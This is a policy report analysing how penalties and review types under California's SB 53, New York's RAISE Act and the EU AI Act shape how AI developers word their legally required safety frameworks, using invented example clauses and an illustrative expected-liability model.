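# How Enforcement Design Affects the Wording of Legally Required AI Safety Frameworks

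## Company-written safety frameworks and the laws that enforce them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The company typically names the dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, describes the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability, and lists the precautions it will take if a model has one. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. California now requires the largest developers to have one, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and in the European Union a framework is part of the main route to compliance with the AI Act. Under both states' laws, a developer can also owe a civil penalty for failing to follow its own framework.

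Legislators left most of the content of these frameworks to the companies. A developer therefore writes the commitments that authorities will later hold it to, knowing the possible consequences of a breach. How firm it makes those commitments may depend on the size of the penalty, who may sue, and whether a reviewer checks only that the company kept its commitments or also whether they were good enough. The legal duties are narrower in some respects and stricter in others than the usual summaries suggest, so this section starts with the legal texts.

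### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Lawmakers in both states acknowledged that they were building on existing practice. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, describe frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already adopted, but say that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave New York's law its present form, contains a nearly identical finding. To fix what they saw as uneven disclosure, legislators made such frameworks compulsory.

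California enacted SB 53 after a broader bill failed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), a 2024 bill called SB 1047 would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to advise on policy instead. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would become a transparency requirement based on the experts' "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its duties took effect at the start of 2026.

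*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind that slogan. Companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain some power to check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law, so how specific a framework has to be was still an open question more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

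Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. She objected at the time that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendments in S. 8828, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced that version with one modelled closely on SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

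In Europe, too, company and official documents have developed together. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in a draft of the EU's code for model providers with relevant passages from leading companies' public documents. Company frameworks can also borrow from official texts. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the evaluation group METR for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on features that existing company policies share.

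### A pair of example clauses

A company can write what looks like the same promise in two very different ways. A specific commitment is one an outsider can check: it has a stated trigger and a stated action, and it makes no appeal to the developer's judgment. Discretionary wording leaves the trigger or the action to that judgment. The two clauses below are invented, as is the test in the first of them. The specific clause reads:

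> We will not deploy any model that scores above 60% on the Harrow Biology Test until our weapons-query filter and our customer identity checks have each passed a test run by an outside laboratory.

The discretionary clause reads:

> Where we judge that a model may present heightened biological risk, we will apply appropriate safeguards before deployment.

Suppose a model scores 64%, and the company releases it while the outside laboratory is still testing the identity checks. Under the specific clause, an investigator can establish a breach from the score, the release date and the state of the laboratory's work alone. Under the discretionary clause, the investigator has to show that the company judged that the model presented heightened risk, and that the filter alone was not "appropriate". The company will have its own experts and reasons on both points.

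Even under the discretionary clause, a company that concluded in an internal memo that its model was dangerous, and then released it with no safeguards, would have trouble defending itself. But for a wide range of less extreme conduct, nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its word. The specific clause has different weaknesses. It does not cover a model that scores 58% but is dangerous in ways the test misses, and it ties the company to two named safeguards even if someone invents a better one. Real clauses can also fall between the two, for instance by naming a score without specifying the safeguards.

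### California: SB 53

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

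The central duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that applies to its frontier models. The words "comply with" create an adherence duty, meaning the developer is legally required to follow its own framework.

The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Four of them make up the core of risk management:

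- the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations that follow from those assessments;
- the review of both before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.

Five more subjects are standards and best practices, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, and internal governance. A final subject is risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

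The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. Developers must describe their thresholds, but California sets none. They must also describe their approach to third-party assessment, but the section doesn't require them to hire an assessor. Of the two example clauses on mitigations, the specific one plainly describes an approach, and the discretionary one arguably does too, though in little detail. Omitting a subject altogether would be a breach, because the law requires developers to publish a "compliant document". It is hard to tell from the text how little a company can write on a subject and still comply.

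Developers may also rewrite their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year, update them "as appropriate", and publish any materially modified version with a justification within 30 days of the change. No one has to approve the change, the new version can be less strict than the old one, and the chapter does not define "material". A developer that found a specific clause inconvenient could therefore replace it with a discretionary one, as long as it published the new version and its reasons on time. This makes the duty to follow the framework weaker than a contractual duty, which one party normally cannot escape just by giving reasons. It is also unclear which version binds the developer between adopting a change and publishing it.

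Outsiders learn whether a company is following its framework mainly from its transparency reports. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It sends summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation, so these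 employees could tell the state about a missed laboratory test that the published summaries left out.

A separate rule covers false statements. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements "made in good faith" that were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception does not apply to any other requirement in the section.

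Suppose the laboratory mistakenly reports that the identity checks have passed, and the company releases the model and announces that it has kept its commitment. The announcement is false, but the good-faith exception would probably cover it because the company reasonably believed it was true. The release would still breach the specific clause on a literal reading, because the checks had not passed and the adherence duty has no good-faith exception. Under the discretionary clause, the same mistake might not be a breach, since a favourable report from an outside laboratory is decent evidence that the safeguards were appropriate. A company that uses discretionary wording therefore gives itself something close to the good-faith defence that the legislature left out of the adherence duty.

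The California Legislature set the sanctions in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, a cap the Legislature lowered from $10 million in a late amendment. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, and the suit does not require proof that anyone was harmed.

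The chapter doesn't define "violation" or "severity", and the lack of a definition for "violation" could matter more than the stated penalty amount. If a company releases one model in breach of one clause and customers use it for six months, the Attorney General might count one violation or many. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without owing a penalty under that section.

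SB 53 adds to the duties companies owe under other laws and leaves existing remedies in place. It is therefore open to argument whether a company that violates its framework could be sued under a general statute such as California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### New York: the RAISE Act as amended

From 1 January 2027, New York will impose almost the same duties as California on almost the same companies, for frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Both states use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. New York's section 1421 repeats California's four verbs, ten subjects, annual review and 30-day rule on amendments. It also repeats the ban on false statements and, like California's law, limits the good-faith exception to that ban.

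Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that the two laws require identical. The laws do list the same subjects, but they introduce the list differently. California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate version requires it to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each one. A New York official could therefore argue that a framework made up of discretionary clauses is not a "compliant document", because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" does not clearly describe in detail how the company handles anything. That argument would be harder to make in California.

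The developer could reasonably reply, however, that the statute requires only detail, which it can provide without committing itself to a particular outcome. It could describe a flexible process at length, naming the committee that decides, the evidence the committee considers and the options open to it. No court has chosen between these readings, since the law is not yet in force, and one may never need to, because an office within New York's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules under the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that California's law does not grant its agency such broad power.

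New York penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This is the last of four breaches in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which covers the same four as California's penalty section. Morrison Foerster read the section the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the penalties as applying to failures to report and to inaccurate information, which could mislead a reader into thinking that breaching the framework carries no penalty.

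The New York Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again depending on severity. Both figures are a tenth of those in the version that Hochul first signed. The lack of a definition of "violation" causes more trouble here than in California, because the maximum rises after the first violation. If a single model release breaches two clauses, it is unclear whether the second breach counts as a later violation.

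Section 1427 also rules out a private right of action, which is a right for private people or firms to sue over a breach of the statute. California's law has no equivalent sentence, though it lets only the Attorney General seek the penalty. Another New York provision preserves a developer's freedom to argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a safety incident. This would help little against a charge that the developer broke its own framework, because that charge does not depend on harm.

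### The European Union: the AI Act and its code

European law places the duty to manage risk in the statute, and a company uses its framework to show that it has met that duty. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models and has a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code nevertheless wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered.

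According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. A provider that mitigates its risks poorly infringes Article 55 whether or not it promised to do better.

Most leading developers show their compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

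That chapter, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires more of a framework than either American statute does. The framework must be "state-of-the-art". It must describe and justify the trigger points at which the company will run extra evaluations and the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a model is acceptable. It must also set out the mitigations each tier would require and estimate when the company expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The discretionary example clause would probably fall short because it contains no tier. Yet the code requires only a "high-level description" of the mitigations, so a company could satisfy that part by stating a trigger and describing in fairly general terms what it would do once a model crossed it.

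Signatories commit to implementing their frameworks and to giving an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, within five business days of confirming the framework. They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is failing. In each reassessment, they must consider whether the framework's measures suit the risks, now and over the coming year, and whether they have followed the framework, and if not, why.

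Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

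Article 101 does not list a company's breach of its own framework as a ground for a fine, but a breach can still matter indirectly. The European Commission announced in its *General FAQ* that, for providers who adhere to the code, it will focus enforcement on whether they continue to do so, and the code requires them to implement their frameworks. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If a company ignored its framework, the Commission would therefore have strong evidence that the company had infringed the Act, but the breach of the framework would not itself be the infringement.

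A signatory that keeps every promise can still be found in breach of the Act, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies outside the code have to show by other means that their measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's measures, and they may face more requests for information. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it is then in the same position as companies outside the code.

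### The three regimes compared

To compare the regimes, this report distinguishes adherence review, which checks whether a developer followed its framework, from adequacy review, which checks whether the framework itself is good enough.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, scaled to severity | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, scaled to severity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
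| Who enforces | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private right of action | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| What counts as a breach | Missing or non-compliant document, false statement, unreported incident, or failure to follow one's own framework | The same four breaches | Intentional or negligent infringement of the Act, or failure to cooperate with the Commission; breach of one's own framework is evidence of infringement |
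| What the reviewer checks | Adherence, and whether the framework covers the ten subjects | Adherence, and whether the framework describes the ten subjects "in detail" | Adherence to the code and the framework, and the adequacy of the provider's risk management |

The regimes differ more sharply in the last row than in their penalties. A developer might publish only the discretionary clause, apply a weak filter that it sincerely considers appropriate, and release its model. California's Attorney General would have little basis for a case, since the company did what it said it would do and its framework touches on the required subject. In New York, the words "in detail" might support a case about the document, but not about the filter. The Commission could directly assess whether the filter mitigates the risk.

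A developer that wrote the specific clause could face the opposite result. Suppose it replaces the identity checks with a safeguard that works better, and releases the model without first amending its framework. This breaks its commitment, which is a breach in both states, although the better safeguard would be a good reason for a small penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission might find no failure to mitigate risk. Under the European code, alternative measures with equal or better results can count as an advance in the state of the art.

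## Three views of how enforcement affects wording

California, New York and the European Union attach legal consequences to documents that companies word themselves, and people disagree about how this affects the wording. Some expect the threat of a penalty to make commitments vaguer. Others think the current penalties are too small and too unlikely to affect wording, and that stronger enforcement would make commitments credible. Still others think the size of the penalty matters less than what the reviewer checks.

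Few people who hold these views set out to explain how companies draft frameworks. Most were criticising SB 53 or defending a change to one company's policy, so readers have to infer their views on drafting from those arguments. Some hold more than one of the views, since a person can consistently think that the fines are too small and that reviewers check the wrong thing.

### Liability makes wording vaguer

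A lawyer reviewing the specific example clause before publication would notice that its 60% threshold and outside laboratory make a breach easy to prove. The lawyer could remove most of that risk by writing "appropriate safeguards" instead, and California's law might well accept the change. The vaguer wording would also give the company a defence in later disputes. OpenAI has already used this kind of defence, calling its framework's wording ambiguous when critics said that its GPT-5.3-Codex release had breached it (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, 2026).

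Perhaps the closest thing to a direct statement of this view about SB 53 is an online comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), a summary by a writer using the name tlevin. The commenter argued that the ban on materially false or misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Someone replied that the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that the state would probably find it hard to prove that a statement didn't qualify. The commenter answered that saying nothing was probably even safer.

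tlevin's response was that companies cannot say nothing, because the law makes them publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter held that the incentive would still operate in interviews and blog posts, where nothing compels a company to speak. tlevin accepted that the incentive exists but thought the penalty for false statements beneficial overall, provided that companies have to say "sufficiently detailed things" about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 "probably" requires. For frameworks, a lot depends on that proviso, because a company that cannot stay silent can still be vague. The adherence duty also gives a company more reason for caution than the ban on false statements does, since it has no good-faith exception.

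*More on SB 53* (2025), a newsletter post critical of the bill, makes a similar prediction about the requirement to brief a company's board every quarter on employees' whistleblowing disclosures. It predicts "box‑checking governance, not better safety practices" because plaintiffs' lawyers could use the briefings to argue that directors knew of a problem and failed to act. It proposes shielding the briefings from private litigants. The analogy is loose because board briefings are internal and frameworks are public, but in both cases the worry is that people write less candidly when they expect a hostile lawyer to read the result. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether companies' transparency reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate".

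A company may also prefer flexible wording for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well, and that otherwise it can make it harder to do the right thing. Staff may have to put great effort into a measure that adds little safety, and people who think a requirement unreasonable tend to meet its literal terms and neglect its purpose.

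Karnofsky also thinks that strict triggers can distort a company's judgment of its own models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds, which would have greatly harmed the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked those capabilities, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. The specific example clause would create the same temptation, because a developer whose model scores 61% has a strong reason to conclude that the test is faulty.

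Karnofsky's post is about voluntary commitments, so it is not evidence that legal liability made anyone's wording vaguer. If anything, it makes that claim harder to test, because a company that deletes a specific clause when a law takes effect may be protecting itself from lawsuits or correcting a commitment it now thinks was a mistake. The published text will often look the same in both cases.

But vague documents carry legal risks too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from case studies in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the liability exposure of responsible developers. This is most plausible for negligence suits, in which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A developer with a detailed account of its tests and safeguards can answer that question much better than one that promised "appropriate safeguards". Under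 an adherence duty, however, the court asks only whether the company did what it said, so each added detail increases the risk of a breach.

Lawyers therefore have to weigh one kind of lawsuit against another, and it isn't obvious which should worry them more. They might try to protect the company against both by keeping detailed records in-house and publishing a vague framework, which would leave the public with the less informative document.

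### Present enforcement is too weak to affect wording

The argument above assumes that companies take the threat of a penalty seriously. Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, doubts that they have much reason to. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, valued at $730 billion, or Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was approaching $20 billion (about $1 million every 26 minutes) when Gallagher wrote.

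The chance of having to pay also looks low. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The Attorney General will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion, so the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) concluded that catching a violation would now depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

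Even a well-founded whistleblower report may not lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, lacks clear powers to make those companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Under a discretionary clause, an employee might report something alarming that breaks no commitment.

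If the penalty is small and rarely imposed, lawyers have little reason to edit a framework because of it, and any vagueness must come mostly from other sources, such as commercial pressure. However, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and Gallagher describes the binding document as the vaguer of the two. A company that thought the law was too weak to matter would have had little reason to separate them. But a second document takes little effort to write, and a state lawsuit would embarrass a company whatever the size of the fine, so the arrangement doesn't prove that the $1 million fine mattered.

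On the more hopeful side of this view, stronger enforcement would make commitments credible. A promise to hold back a profitable model is worth little to customers or governments if the company can break the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without such a law developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety efforts as models became more powerful. It later welcomed the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon commitments quietly. But a company can still abandon a commitment publicly and, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complains, only has to publish an updated policy to do so.

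Competition is the main reason to think that developers would like to make firmer promises than they do now. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's old policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), were initially negative about the revised policy, but they agree that a company that slows down by itself may fall behind. They note that Anthropic's new policy starts from a lower level of future safeguards, and that the company will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

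A bigger fine for companies that break their own frameworks would not solve this problem by itself. It would hold each company to its promises, but a rival that had promised very little could keep releasing models without any legal risk. The careful company would be at a greater disadvantage than before, because it could no longer quietly match its rival. To protect it, the law would have to set a minimum for everyone, which requires a reviewer who can reject a framework for promising too little. Supporters of stronger enforcement who rely on the competition argument are therefore partly arguing for a different kind of review.

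### The kind of review matters more than the fine

The less a company promises, the more easily it can pass an adherence review. Gallagher makes this point about audits, which many critics of SB 53 recommend. Gallagher argues that an auditor who asked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably answer yes, because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with. The audits in the earlier version of SB 53 would have had the same limitation. According to Transformer, they would have checked whether developers were keeping their safety promises, and an auditor doing that has no reason to object to a modest promise.

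As an extreme case, Americans for Responsible Innovation reads SB 53 as allowing a company to write, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think them important. That company could follow its framework perfectly. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion by rating the law against ten principles on a four-level scale. It gives accountability the second-lowest rating, "vague", partly because the law does not mandate independent audits. The analysis describes what SB 53 provides as "disclosure of intentions", whereas the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

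Adequacy review changes the lawyer's calculation because a weak or empty clause becomes a problem in itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues show roughly how this might work in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" lowered a company's score because an outsider cannot tell from them what the company will do. A bad score from researchers only causes a company some embarrassment, but an official reviewer with similar criteria and the power to issue fines could penalize it for the same phrases.

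Stelling and colleagues think that how specific a framework should be depends on its purpose. Flexible language may be appropriate when a company uses its framework to develop its own understanding of new risks. It is a bigger problem when legislators want the framework to let outsiders hold the company to account. The researchers think current frameworks suit internal learning better than accountability. SB 53 uses the same document for both purposes, which may be one reason people who have read the same frameworks disagree about how bad the vagueness is.

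The main objection to adequacy review is that somebody has to decide what is adequate. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, who argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe them. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but denies that companies should therefore write their own. In American financial reporting, an expert nonprofit body writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government defines the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them.

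*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a version that relies on a reward. A government commission would license private bodies to publish technical standards for safety and security. Developers could choose to seek certification, and a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could also revoke it for non-compliance. A developer would gain nothing from making vague promises, because the private body would judge it against the published standards. But the scheme depends heavily on how well the private body writes those standards, since phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" would make them vague too.

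### A drafting model

Some arithmetic helps to show where these views really conflict. Suppose that a company wants to estimate what a clause could cost it in penalties. It can multiply four quantities:

expected liability = b × d × w × F

Here *b* is the chance that the company departs from the clause, *d* is the chance that an enforcer learns of the departure and sues, *w* is the chance that the enforcer wins, and *F* is the penalty. The company pays only if all three happen, so the chances multiply.

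These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Let *b* be 0.2 and *d* be 0.5 for both example clauses. Let *w* be 0.8 for the specific clause, because a breach of it is easier to prove, and 0.1 for the discretionary one. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $80,000, for the specific clause and $10,000 for the discretionary one.

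If the penalty rises to $600 million, the specific clause costs $48 million and the discretionary one $6 million. That penalty is 3% of a $20 billion turnover, which matches the European maximum for a company of that size. No regime currently fines a company that much just for breaking its own framework, so this is a thought experiment about a much tougher version of California's law.

Finally, suppose a reviewer also judges adequacy, and the company faces a 10% chance of a $600 million fine because the reviewer finds the discretionary clause inadequate. That adds $60 million to the expected cost of the clause.

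| Illustrative case | Specific clause | Discretionary clause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty, adherence review only | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| $600 million penalty, adherence review only | $48 million | $6 million |
| $600 million penalty, with a 10% chance of a fine for an inadequate discretionary clause | $48 million | $66 million |

Under adherence review alone, the specific clause costs eight times as much as the discretionary one at any penalty, so a larger fine widens the gap, from $70,000 to $42 million. This supports the prediction that liability makes wording vaguer. It also supports the claim that California's present law hardly matters, because $70,000 is trivial for a company with billions in revenue and almost any other consideration could outweigh it. Lawyers would take a $42 million difference into account.

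Adequacy review can reverse the order, and whether it does depends little on the size of the fine. Under adherence review, the specific clause costs more than the discretionary one by *b* × *d* × (0.8 − 0.1) × *F*, or 7% of the penalty. The discretionary clause therefore becomes more expensive once the risk of a fine for inadequacy exceeds 7%, provided that the same maximum applies to both kinds of breach. With a $1 million penalty and a 10% risk, the discretionary clause would cost $110,000 and the specific clause $80,000. The order is the same as with the larger fine, but the amounts are too small to matter much.

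Specific clauses can be inadequate too. A reviewer might object that a threshold of 60% is too high, or that the test misses important dangers. If the specific clause carried a 4% risk of a fine for inadequacy, its expected cost would rise from $48 million to $72 million, and the discretionary clause would again be cheaper. The lawyer's advice therefore depends on how much more often the reviewer rejects discretionary clauses than specific ones. A reviewer who rejected both equally often would raise every developer's expected costs without changing that advice.

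Stronger enforcement of adherence can also counteract adequacy review. Suppose more plaintiffs gain the right to sue and *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At the $600 million penalty, the specific clause then costs $86.4 million, while the discretionary clause costs $70.8 million, even with the 10% risk of a fine for inadequacy. A legislature that added both private lawsuits and adequacy review could find that the lawsuits cancelled the review's effect on wording.

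The model is crude even as an account of penalties. It uses the same value of *d* for both clauses, although an enforcer with limited staff would probably prefer the case it is more likely to win, which would make the specific clause look even worse. It also ignores the company's right to amend its framework. A developer that foresees half of its departures and amends the clause before each one would halve *b*, cutting the cost of the specific clause from $48 million to $24 million. The freedom to rewrite frameworks, which critics of SB 53 dislike, therefore makes specific promises less risky to publish.

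### What the model leaves out

Besides penalties, companies care about their reputations, which can push them toward clearer or vaguer wording. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old commitment to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. Breaking a clear promise is more embarrassing than breaking a vague one, so a company that fears embarrassment may avoid clear promises, just as one that fears fines would. But it may also want credit for making them, particularly from customers. *Catastrophic Liability* claims that comprehensive documentation brings competitive advantages, and a bank or hospital might well prefer a supplier whose commitments it can check.

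Specific wording is also useful inside the company. Karnofsky believes that without something very like its old policy, Anthropic would have made its models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The work concerned misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and it required many teams with different priorities to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them running cheaply, while others dealt with customers who wanted exemptions and with partners who supplied the models on other platforms. A published goal that the leadership supported gave all of them a reason to treat the work as important, whereas a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" would have given them much less to coordinate around.

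This is one company's experience, described by someone closely involved, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received. He also concludes that goals worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. Security targets that seemed out of reach led staff either to gamble on unlikely solutions or to make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. If he is right, a precise but unrealistic clause may guide staff no better than a vague one.

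A specific clause may change what the company does, which matters most for the argument about stronger enforcement. The model treats *b*, the chance of a departure, as fixed, but a large and likely penalty gives a company a reason to comply. Suppose that whenever the company is tempted to depart from either clause, waiting for the outside laboratory would cost it $50 million in delayed sales. If it breaks the specific clause, its expected penalty is *d* × *w* × *F*, which is $400,000 under the $1 million maximum and $240 million under the $600 million maximum. A company that cared only about money would therefore release its AI model under the smaller maximum and wait under the larger one. Under the discretionary clause, the expected penalty is at most $30 million, so it would release the AI model in either case.

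Outsiders who can make the same calculation would believe the specific promise only if breaking it carried the larger fine. That fine would also make the promise less costly for the company, which would face a 20% chance of having to wait, at an expected cost of $10 million, but would no longer expect to pay the $48 million in penalties. The discretionary clause would still cost $6 million. If being believed were worth more than $4 million to the company, it would choose the specific clause, even though no reviewer judged adequacy.

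This is the best argument that stronger enforcement could make wording firmer, but it depends on the numbers. If waiting cost the company $300 million, it would break the specific clause even with the larger fine. The argument also assumes that the company can keep its promise by trying. A clause that it might breach by accident, through a mistaken test result or an employee's error, remains dangerous, so the lawyer's advice to avoid it still makes sense. A large penalty might therefore encourage precise promises about things the company fully controls, such as waiting for a report, and discourage them about things it doesn't, such as whether a safeguard will work.

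### Rules, standards and uncertain law

Scholars of law and economics have long debated whether legal commands should be precise or vague. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers set the permissible speed before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers must determine the right content in advance, while standards take more work to use because drivers must predict what a court will say and the court must decide each case. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better for conduct that occurs often, since the work of writing a rule is done once and serves many decisions. For rare and varied conduct,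 it may take less work to let courts decide cases as they arise.

By that test, the case for precise frameworks is mixed. A few developers release a modest number of major models each year, and the risks change with each generation, so a precise clause may be out of date before a developer has used it much. But a developer's staff make many smaller decisions under the same clause, such as whether to exempt a customer from a filter, and a settled answer would help them.

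Kaplow's lawmaker, though, chooses the form that serves society best, while a developer writing a framework chooses based on its own interests. The developer pays for the research needed to set a sensible threshold and takes on extra liability if the threshold is precise, but much of the burden of vague wording falls on investigators, courts and the public. Developers are therefore likely to write vaguely more often than Kaplow's reasoning would justify, even if they all act in good faith.

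The discretionary example clause is also looser than a standard in Kaplow's sense. A court decides what counts as an excessive speed, but "where we judge" leaves the decision to the company. Under adherence review, an enforcer may have only the company's own opinion to apply. Adequacy review makes the clause more like a true standard, because an outside official decides after the event what it required.

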